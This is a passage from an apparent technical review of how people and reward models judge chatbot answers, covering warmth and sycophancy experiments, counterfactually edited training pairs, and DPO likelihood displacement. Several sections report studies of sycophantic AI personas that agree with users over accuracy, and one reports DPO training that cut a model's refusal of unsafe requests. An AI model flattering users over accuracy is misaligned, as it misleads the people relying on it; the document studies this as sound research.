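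| Assistant | Rated warmth (1–7) | Rated use of personal background (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no context | 4.24 | 3.89 | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, with context | 4.73 | 5.52 | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, no context | 5.37 | 3.86 | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, with context | 5.46 | 5.74 | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

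The last column covers only people who had approved the budget at first.

Both manipulation checks succeeded but also revealed unintended changes. Adding personal context made the neutral assistant seem warmer. It also lengthened the answers by 21 words, and both warmth and context made them easier to read. After Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor context alone had a significant effect. Because the instructions had caused the changes in length and readability, this adjustment can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of warmth and context.

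The plain assistant did most to lower confidence in the experts. Warmth or context alone weakened its influence, while the two together restored most of it. The interaction is

$$(8.2 - 4.0) - (4.4 - 11.5) = 11.3 \text{ points},$$

with a 95% interval from about 2 to 21 after adjustment for participants' characteristics. A researcher who had tested warmth only without context would have concluded that it makes an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one, but they didn't test this.

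The decisions show no such pattern. Whichever assistant they had, between 54% and 60% of the people who initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. With about 70 of them in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is around 16 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of tone on decisions.

Across all four groups, confidence in the experts fell by an average of only 7 points, yet 57% of those who first approved the budget changed their decision. Someone could think well of the experts' evaluation and still decide that the city should spend the money on other services. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so it can't show exactly how many people the assistant persuaded. However, only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so second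 thoughts alone are unlikely to explain the 57%.

### Approval without more influence

Studies of sycophancy also show that ratings and influence can change independently. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. After simulated users repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the objective persona's final answers were correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline's 59.6% and the most sycophantic persona's 8.7%.

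In conversations about topics such as a four-day working week, 200 people rated the objective persona lowest. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But the personas didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. In a separate study of email writing, the quality of the final drafts didn't differ detectably either.

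Naveed and Fain did not show that people prefer inaccurate answers. They measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the opinion topics had no correct answers. Their instructions changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed.

The two sycophantic personas scored no higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit when people judged replies to personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when they became flattering. How people respond to flattery depends on how much of it there is and on the alternative, which may help to reconcile two other results. Crowd workers in the five-feature study were evenly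 split over flattering answers, whereas participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

Changing what people think of a chatbot may not protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how it affected them. The study measured perceptions by asking about trust and objectivity, and influence by asking whether people felt they were in the right in a conflict and meant to make amends.

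### Following an adviser known to be wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between belief and reliance. In its first experiment, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser run by GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. The fifth was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer.

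| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students learned from the adviser's record, but an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded most of them. Random switching would have produced a persuasion rate of about 40%. Students who had met this adviser noticed its poor record, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7 in the exit survey. The adviser's success rate did not differ detectably between false answers (82%) and true ones (76%).

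Chatbot users seldom learn the correct answer straight after a conversation. Jones and colleagues report that without such feedback, an adviser's record didn't affect its influence. Consistently wrong advisers persuaded people 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%. These rates don't apply to a single written answer with a planted error, because they come from live conversations in which the adviser could answer objections.

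### Whether the 2023 findings still hold

Wu and Aji collected ratings from GPT-4 and Claude-1, which are now several generations old. Both models penalized grammatical mistakes, and GPT-4 penalized them more heavily than major factual errors, but these results can't be used to predict how current LLM judges behave.

Chatbots' errors have also changed. For their experiment on warm answers, Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that two chatbots had both answered badly in an earlier public dataset. Current models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves, looking for topics on which sources conflict. A modern chatbot is less likely to recommend ten cups of coffee a day than to name the wrong South American country for plant diversity, and raters will probably find that second kind of error harder to spot than the ones in Wu and Aji's study.

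The main finding about people is that they often miss errors and take tone as a guide to correctness. It has held up well in the hedging experiment and the conversations with wrong advisers, which used newer systems and measured different outcomes. The narrower claim that crowd workers prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one rests on regenerated answers from 2023, and no newer experiment repeats the comparison. The effect of warmth is less settled, since warmth increased agreement in one experiment and reduced persuasion in another.

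Raters can now also check facts with other AI tools. In the experiment on warm answers, participants who consulted such tools were more accurate, while those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. This is only an association, because participants chose what to consult, but crowd workers who check every answer with a second chatbot may catch errors that raters missed in 2023.

An updated study could take correct answers from a current model, make a copy of each with one error added, and write both in each tone, as in the four leap-year versions. Different people should answer the questions about preference, belief and reliance, because one reply can influence the next. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked answers for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. Liking an answer can also affect judgements of fact. When Hosking and colleagues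 showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

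## Training models on edited pairs

Developers can also add edited responses to a training set, for example to teach a reward model to stop rewarding padding or to penalize factual errors more heavily. This is called counterfactual data augmentation. Each training pair needs a label for which response is better, and the edit alone doesn't provide one.

### Where the labels come from

People can compare the two versions, as they did in the experiments above, and their choices become the labels. The developer can instead assume the result, for instance by always marking the version with a planted error as the loser. The developer can also mark a pair as a tie, to teach the model not to let the edited attribute affect its score.

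| Label | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People's choice | Raters compare the hedged and confident leap-year answers | Raters miss errors or share a bias, and the model learns to do the same |
| Assumed loss | The five-year answer always loses | The edit didn't make the answer worse, or the attribute suits some prompts |
| Tie | The padded answer ties with the original | The edit added or dropped something that matters |

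The labels also differ in how far they push the scores apart. Suppose a training set has many pairs of one kind, and the version with more of the target attribute wins in a share $p$ of them. If $\Delta$ is that version's lead in score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

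If people choose the longer version 34% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model scores it 0.66 points below the shorter one, a mild penalty. A tie counts as half a win for each version, so the loss is lowest when their scores are equal. But if the developer always labels the shorter version as preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The size of the penalty then depends on when training stops, not on how strongly people dislike long answers.

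For correctness, an assumed loss is often a better label than the raters' choices. If 40% of raters notice a planted error and the rest guess, the correct version wins only 70% of comparisons, and the model learns to score it only 0.85 points higher. With labels based on an answer key, the version with the error would lose every time. Tone and length have no answer key, so an assumed loss for a confident or lengthy answer only records the developer's opinion.

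### Penalizing five style features

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the four reward models from their five-feature experiment on edited pairs. They took pairs from the models' original training data in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They then paired the original chosen response with the rewritten one, and assumed in every case that the original chosen response was preferred.

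The two responses in each pair have different origins, so these are not edited pairs in the strict sense. The responses differ in the added jargon and in whatever made the annotators originally prefer one of them. That original difference makes the label fairly reliable, since adding jargon to the worse response will seldom make it the better one. It also weakens the training signal, because a reward model that already scores the chosen response much higher has almost no loss left to reduce. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the jargon raised the rejected response's score close to or above the chosen one's.

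Another difference is that GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing responses. The reward models could therefore have learned to penalize GPT-4o's writing style. The test pairs couldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions.

The researchers made 500 to 1,000 rewrites per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Retraining reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench essentially unchanged. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

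| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with more | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. Even for jargon, the models may not have become better at telling which technical answers people would accept. By the earlier formula, chance disagreement fell from 49% before retraining to 34% after it, only because the models now choose jargon about as rarely as people do. That 15-point fall accounts for nearly all of the 17-point improvement. For length, the same formula predicts a fall of 5 points, slightly more than the models achieved.

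### Overcorrection

After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had no excess preference for either feature before retraining, but every new pair labeled the response with the feature as the worse one. Retraining therefore pushed their preference below the human rate for structure and further below it for sycophancy. Both increases in miscalibration are small enough to be noise, but they are in the direction that one-sided labels would produce.

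A developer can avoid this by measuring how often people prefer a feature before making any training pairs. If the model's rate already matches, no correction is needed. If the model's rate is higher, the developer can collect human labels, or stop training once the model's rate on a separate set of pairs reaches the human rate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together, leaving out the two features for which results had got worse. With 500 rewrites for each feature, the models' preference rate for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate. Their preference rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate. The combined training lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

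### Editing quality and leaving style alone

A list of features to penalize covers only the biases that someone has already found. Crome, the training method that Srivastava and colleagues propose in their paper on causal rubrics, instead edits attributes that should matter. This is meant to make the model more responsive to quality so that it relies less on style, including stylistic features that nobody has listed.

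The training data starts with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five quality attributes, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It then edits one attribute at a time, improving the rejected answer and worsening the chosen one. Each edited answer is paired with its original, and the better version is treated as the preferred answer. With five attributes and two answers, this makes about ten new pairs for every old one.

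Ties are harder to make. A model asked to change only an answer's style may also change its content, and labeling that pair a tie would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference. Srivastava and colleagues instead attach two existing, unedited answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about global warming are equally useless as replies to a question about cooking, so the pair is a tie even if one is better formatted.

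The training loss has a term for each kind of label:

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right].$$

In the first sum, $\Delta$ is the better answer's lead, and in the second it is the gap between the tied answers. The tie term is smallest when that gap is zero, and the researchers set its weight $\lambda$ to 1. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the tie term, which would push tied answers apart. This must be a misprint, since the text describes the effect correctly.)

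Before training, a filter removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already predicts well. Let $q$ be the probability that this model assigns to one answer winning, and let the target be 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The filter keeps a pair only if $q$ is more than 0.2 away from its target. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The filter saves computing time, but it also tends to keep mislabelled pairs. If an edit meant to worsen an answer leaves it just as good, $q$ will be near 0.5 while the target is still 1 or 0, so the pair will stay in.

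The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that uses answers from other questions. reWordBench tests whether a model still ranks answers correctly after paraphrasing, typos and similar changes. reWordBench wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description.

| Training data | UltraFeedback, new pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
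|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome has a large advantage on test pairs unlike its training data but none on pairs similar to it. The difference in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment also appeared mainly on unfamiliar pairs. Crome's largest gain on RewardBench was in safety, from 77.5% with the original pairs to 87.1%. It scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% compared with 69.2%) when the model scored each answer separately.

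The ties helped a good deal. Training on quality edits alone did worse on both benchmarks than any version with ties. Ties made by attaching unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style.

The choice of editing model also matters. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the editor, so about half of that lead seems to depend on a strong editor.

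Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers to harmful requests. When the models chose from 32 answers, the harmful-compliance rate was 42.1% with ordinary training and 39.4% with Crome. With two answers, Crome's rate was 32.2%, so a larger choice of answers still made the results less safe, though by less than with ordinary training.

One of their published examples shows how labels of this kind can conflict. The question was a request for a table of two causes of global warming. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. To make it less concise, Gemini added filler but also explained that the gases absorb infrared radiation. Training on the second pair therefore penalizes a correct explanation along with the wordiness. The researchers acknowledge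 that quality edits also change other features, and they use ties on unrelated questions to correct for this. Those ties can teach the model to ignore the extra length, but not to credit the explanation when the question calls for one.

### Separating length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025; appeared at AAAI 2026) combines two kinds of edit for a single attribute, length. The first changes the length but keeps the content, by adding or cutting filler and repetition. The second keeps the length but worsens the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones. The paper sorts responses into five length bands and treats those in the same band as equally long.

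The researchers selected 50,000 pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer response, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about 945,000 variants. A reference model then scored the pairs. Its preference flips if it prefers a long response $A$ to a short response $B$, but prefers $B$ to $A'$, a version of $A$ cut to the length of $B$. The method classes the original preference as length bias if more than half of a pair's variants cause flips, which happened in 47.4% of pairs.

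In the new training data for those pairs, $B$ is preferred to $A'$, and $A$ is preferred to $A''$, a version of the same length with worse content. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 412,286 training pairs.

The label that $B$ beats $A'$ is the weak point, because the original annotators preferred $A$ and may well have preferred $A'$ to $B$ too if it really has the same content. The reference model's preference could flip because of length bias, because cutting $A$ removed a detail, or because the model reacts erratically to any rewording. An automatic filter for lost content passed more than 99% of the variants, so it probably wasn't strict. Testing paraphrases of $A$ at its original length would show how often the preference flips when length stays the same.

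Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model matched these preferences 24.9% of the time, so it mostly picked the longer response. After full retraining, it matched them 49.3% of the time, and its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Retraining removed the preference for length but left the model close to chance on both tests.

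The chatbots trained with these reward models improved more than those scores would suggest. Their win rate against answers from Llama 2 rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, while their average answer became 45% shorter. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model a separate output for length, produced answers of about the same length but won only 11.3% of comparisons. The chatbots and reward models had only 3 billion parameters and came from a 2023 model family. Results might differ with a stronger reward model, which wrong labels could harm more.

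### Using edits to weight existing labels

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses no new labels. It uses edits only to identify ordinary training pairs that are likely to teach a reward model to rely on style. Fixed rules neutralize the chosen response's formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases and leave the rejected response unchanged.

Let $m$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and $m_k$ its lead after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the pair's sensitivity is

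$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \times (\text{share of edits that make } m_k < 0),$$

where $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for reversing the preference. The pair's weight in training is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

If the chosen response leads by 2.0 points and neutralizing its formatting cuts the lead to 1.4, then $s$ is 0.6 and the pair counts for 40% of its normal weight. Every pair keeps at least 10% of its normal weight.

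The reward model changes as it trains, so Liu and colleagues keep recalculating the weights. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can tell substance from style, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% with ordinary training and 73.1% with *DynaCF*. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the score to 66.4%. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned to rely on style, so the effects of the edits on its scores don't reliably show which pairs will teach it to.

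On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where style favours the worse answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, a useful gain, but only to the level of random guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Editing mistakes do less harm with weighting than with the other methods, because the original human labels stay in place. If a rule deletes something useful along with the formatting, at worst a good pair counts for less. But weighting adds no new examples for the model to learn from. If nearly every pair in a dataset favors the longer answer, weighting reduces how much the model learns overall without showing it a case where the shorter answer wins.

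### Why direct preference optimization can lower both probabilities

Reward models can learn from near-identical pairs without special precautions, because lowering both scores equally changes nothing. But in DPO, the scores come from the chatbot's probabilities, which must add up to 1 across all possible responses. If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely.

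A response's implicit score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the chatbot divided by its probability under the reference model. If $r_w$ is this score for the chosen response and $r_l$ the score for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the probability of the chosen response falls from 2% to 1% and that of the rejected one falls from 2% to 0.1%, the loss improves, even though the chatbot is half as likely to give the chosen response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses during such training.

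An invented example with three one-word answers shows how this happens. Suppose the chatbot represents each word by one number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the chatbot to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of the difference between their numbers, $-1 - (-2) = +1$, which is also the direction of "Yes". Each step multiplies every word's weight by $e$ raised to that word's number, then rescales the weights to total 100%.

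| Invented data | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After one step | 70% | 1.4% | 29% |
| After two steps | 25% | 0.2% | 75% |

Each training step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" in favor of "No", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more probable than both. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, including the negative meaning that made them the right kind of answer.

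Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The result can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

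When the same researchers used DPO on full responses to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the training pair were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

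### Which similar pairs cause trouble

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the condition for one training step. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. The changes in the two log-probabilities are approximately

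$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. If the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 9 and their overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5, the changes are $-C$ and $-4C$, so both responses become less likely. With no overlap, the chosen response would rise and the rejected one would fall. In simplified settings, the researchers show that the overlap grows as two responses share more of their words.

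This is a problem for edited pairs. The right and wrong leap-year answers are identical up to "four" and "five", so the words before the change contribute nothing to the loss. Training then raises the probability of the remaining words after "four" and lowers the probability of the same words after "five". Because the two contexts are so similar, lowering the probability after "five" can also lower it after "four".

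According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had already found in 2024 that DPO lowers the probability of chosen responses when the edit distance between the two responses in each pair is small.

Razin and colleagues replied that wording is the wrong measure of similarity. They look instead at hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. Let $s_w$ be the sum of these lists over the words of the chosen response and $s_l$ the sum for the rejected one. Their score, called CHES, is

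$$s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall. To test it, they sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. When they sorted the pairs by edit distance instead, the probability rose in almost every group.

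That is good evidence that CHES works better on ordinary data, but it doesn't rule out problems with pairs made by editing. Few ordinary pairs differ by a single word, though Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found some in UltraFeedback, including one in which both responses were just "Female."

The CHES formula also suggests that the kind of edit matters. When one word changes, the two sums are almost equal and the score is close to zero. When the rejected version is a padded copy with about twice as many words, $s_l$ is roughly twice $s_w$, and the score is close to $\lVert s_w \rVert^2$, which is large. Pairs that teach a chatbot not to pad may therefore carry more risk than pairs with a one-word error. Nobody seems to have tested this on edited pairs, but Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs.

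### Remedies

Razin and colleagues favour filtering. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised the refusal rate more than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response. However, a filter that discards pairs with similar responses may discard most of a dataset of edited pairs.

Other remedies change the loss and keep the pairs. Pal and colleagues add a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor slightly below 1, so that training pushes it down less hard. This raises the probability of chosen responses but reduces the margin between the two, and the researchers advise keeping the factor close to 1. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* specifies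 a direction for each response separately. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two implicit scores, one version of its loss is

$$-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l),$$

which falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely.

The same paper reports the best case for training on revised responses. GPT-4 Turbo made limited improvements to 32,000 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and each revision beat its original. Of four comparable datasets, this one produced the strongest model, ahead of one in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answers from scratch. Training on it with the new loss raised the model's score on a demanding benchmark by 7.65%. However, the original and revised answers differed by 1,108 characters on average, compared with 1,258 for two answers sampled separately from the same model. The result therefore supports revising answers but provides little evidence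 about one-word edits.

Work on displacement has continued without producing a standard solution. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and introduces pairs in a planned order. On UltraFeedback, it did better than CHES filtering, Pal and colleagues' penalty, or an added term for the chosen response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response under certain conditions, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. For models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) kept the chosen response's implicit score near +10, compared with about +2 under DPO, and produced a slightly larger margin. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still called displacement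 a critical issue.

Some falls in probability need no remedy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO improves chatbots' answers despite causing displacement, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A developer who trains on edited pairs with DPO should track the probability of the chosen responses and read what the chatbot now writes for the same prompts, because the DPO loss won't show whether it has started to make errors such as saying that leap years come every six years.

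## Whether results hold beyond the edited attribute

An edited-pair experiment estimates how one attribute affects one group of judges in one set of responses. Developers usually want to draw wider conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. If judges reject padding in edited pairs, a developer may expect padded answers to lose ordinary comparisons too, and other people to reject padding in answers to other prompts. A developer who trains a reward model on the pairs may hope that the model will also score jargon lower, and that a chatbot trained with it will write shorter answers.

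### From edited pairs to ordinary ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices in their edited pairs with the choices recorded in 2,500 ordinary examples from a reward-model training set. For each pair, they measured the difference between the two responses in a feature, such as the number of tokens or the presence of a list, and correlated it with the choice. The correlation was similar in both datasets for length, vagueness and sycophancy. In the edited pairs, it was much higher for structure and lower for jargon. The preference rates for those two features also differ widely.

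| Feature | Ordinary pairs in which only one response had it | Edited pairs, by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | About 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% |

For individual raters, the majority rates of 90% and 20.9% correspond to roughly 80% and 30%, which are still far from the ordinary figures.

The preference rates are easier to compare than the correlations. Suppose that a share $s$ of pairs differ in a yes-or-no feature, that judges choose the response with the feature in a share $p$ of those pairs, and that the order is random. The correlation is then

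$$\sqrt{s}\,(2p - 1).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the correlation between the feature and people's choices is 0.8 if every pair differs in the feature, as in an edited set, but 0.4 if only a quarter do. Correlations can therefore differ between edited and ordinary data even when people's preferences are the same.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features stand out more in edited pairs. This could explain the result for structure, since people who like lists will choose them more consistently when they have fewer other things to judge. It explains the result for jargon less well, because people leaned slightly towards jargon in ordinary pairs and strongly against it in edited ones. A more likely reason is that specialist terms in ordinary answers often come with specialist knowledge, whereas the edits added terms that the answer didn't need. In one sample pair, the original has exercise "helps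 maintain healthy blood pressure", and the edited version has "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Someone who dislikes the edited phrase may still want a medical answer to name the right drug.

Reward models trained on ordinary pairs may distinguish poorly between these two uses of jargon. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

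The agreement on length is weaker evidence than it appears. The ordinary examples came from a collection that includes OffsetBias, which NCSOFT built to counter biases in reward models, so they aren't typical of everyday choices. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Yet in the edited pairs, which used questions from the same site but mostly tested padding, people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

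An experimenter can bring the two kinds of evidence closer together by measuring how much answers to the same prompt usually differ and making edits of that size. The edits should also vary in wording, since Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may miss much of the natural variety in how a feature appears.

### The dispute over edited training data for classifiers

Researchers who train text classifiers have disagreed since 2019 about whether training on edited texts improves a model beyond the features that were edited. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes.

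Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had no reason to change such words, so the words appeared about equally often under both labels in the combined data and no longer helped predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on 3,400 reviews of each kind.

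| Test data | Original reviews only | Half original, half revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

When trained on revised reviews, BERT lost less than two points on the original kind of review and gained about four or five on text from other sources. These gains are good evidence that training on edited data can improve results beyond edited tests.

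The same researchers also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used those edits to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They compared training on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. The model trained on the edited set did no better on sentences from a wider range of sources. Adding edits to the 1,700 original examples improved the model, but an equally large set of ordinary examples worked just as well. The edited set was also less varied because it contained near-copies, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

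RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to a sentence, which introduces the word "not" without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradictions. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed that contradictions made up a larger share of sentences with a negative word in the edited data than in the original data.

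### How a model can learn only what editors changed

Joshi and He explain the failures with an example. A premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears under both labels, so a classifier trained on these examples can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number. It may then miss the contradiction when another editor changes "two" to "three".

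To test this, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training examples | Test: inserted words | Test: swapped words | Test: negation | Test: deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Edited by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
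| Edited by swapping words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 61.8% |

Training on each type of edit gave the best results on tests of that same type. Training on insertions also helped with deletions, which are insertions in reverse, but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Testing only on the type of edit used in training would not have shown that loss.

They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. In their setting, the genuine features together are as informative as the misleading ones, and informativeness depends on the squared distance between the two classes' averages. Training on edited data makes the classifier worse than training without it if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine features' total informativeness.

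More varied edits help. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy on outside sentences rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a method that allows looser edits, did better than crowd workers' minimal edits in most tests of sentiment classifiers on unfamiliar sources. The minimal edits were better only for recognising other edits written by people. Looser edits cover more of the language but make it harder to tell which change affected a judge, so experimenters may need tight edits for measurement and looser ones for training.

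Differences in the amount of data and the model used partly explain the dispute. For natural language inference, Joshi and He found edited data useful below about 2,000 examples, after which the same amount of ordinary data did better. Edited data made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy on outside sentences (60.2% compared with 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Kaushik and colleagues got their gains on a different task, with a few thousand reviews and models no stronger than BERT. Current language models have already been trained on far more varied text, so edits are likely to bring less general benefit and more risk of narrowing the features the model relies on.

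### Unedited features in reward models

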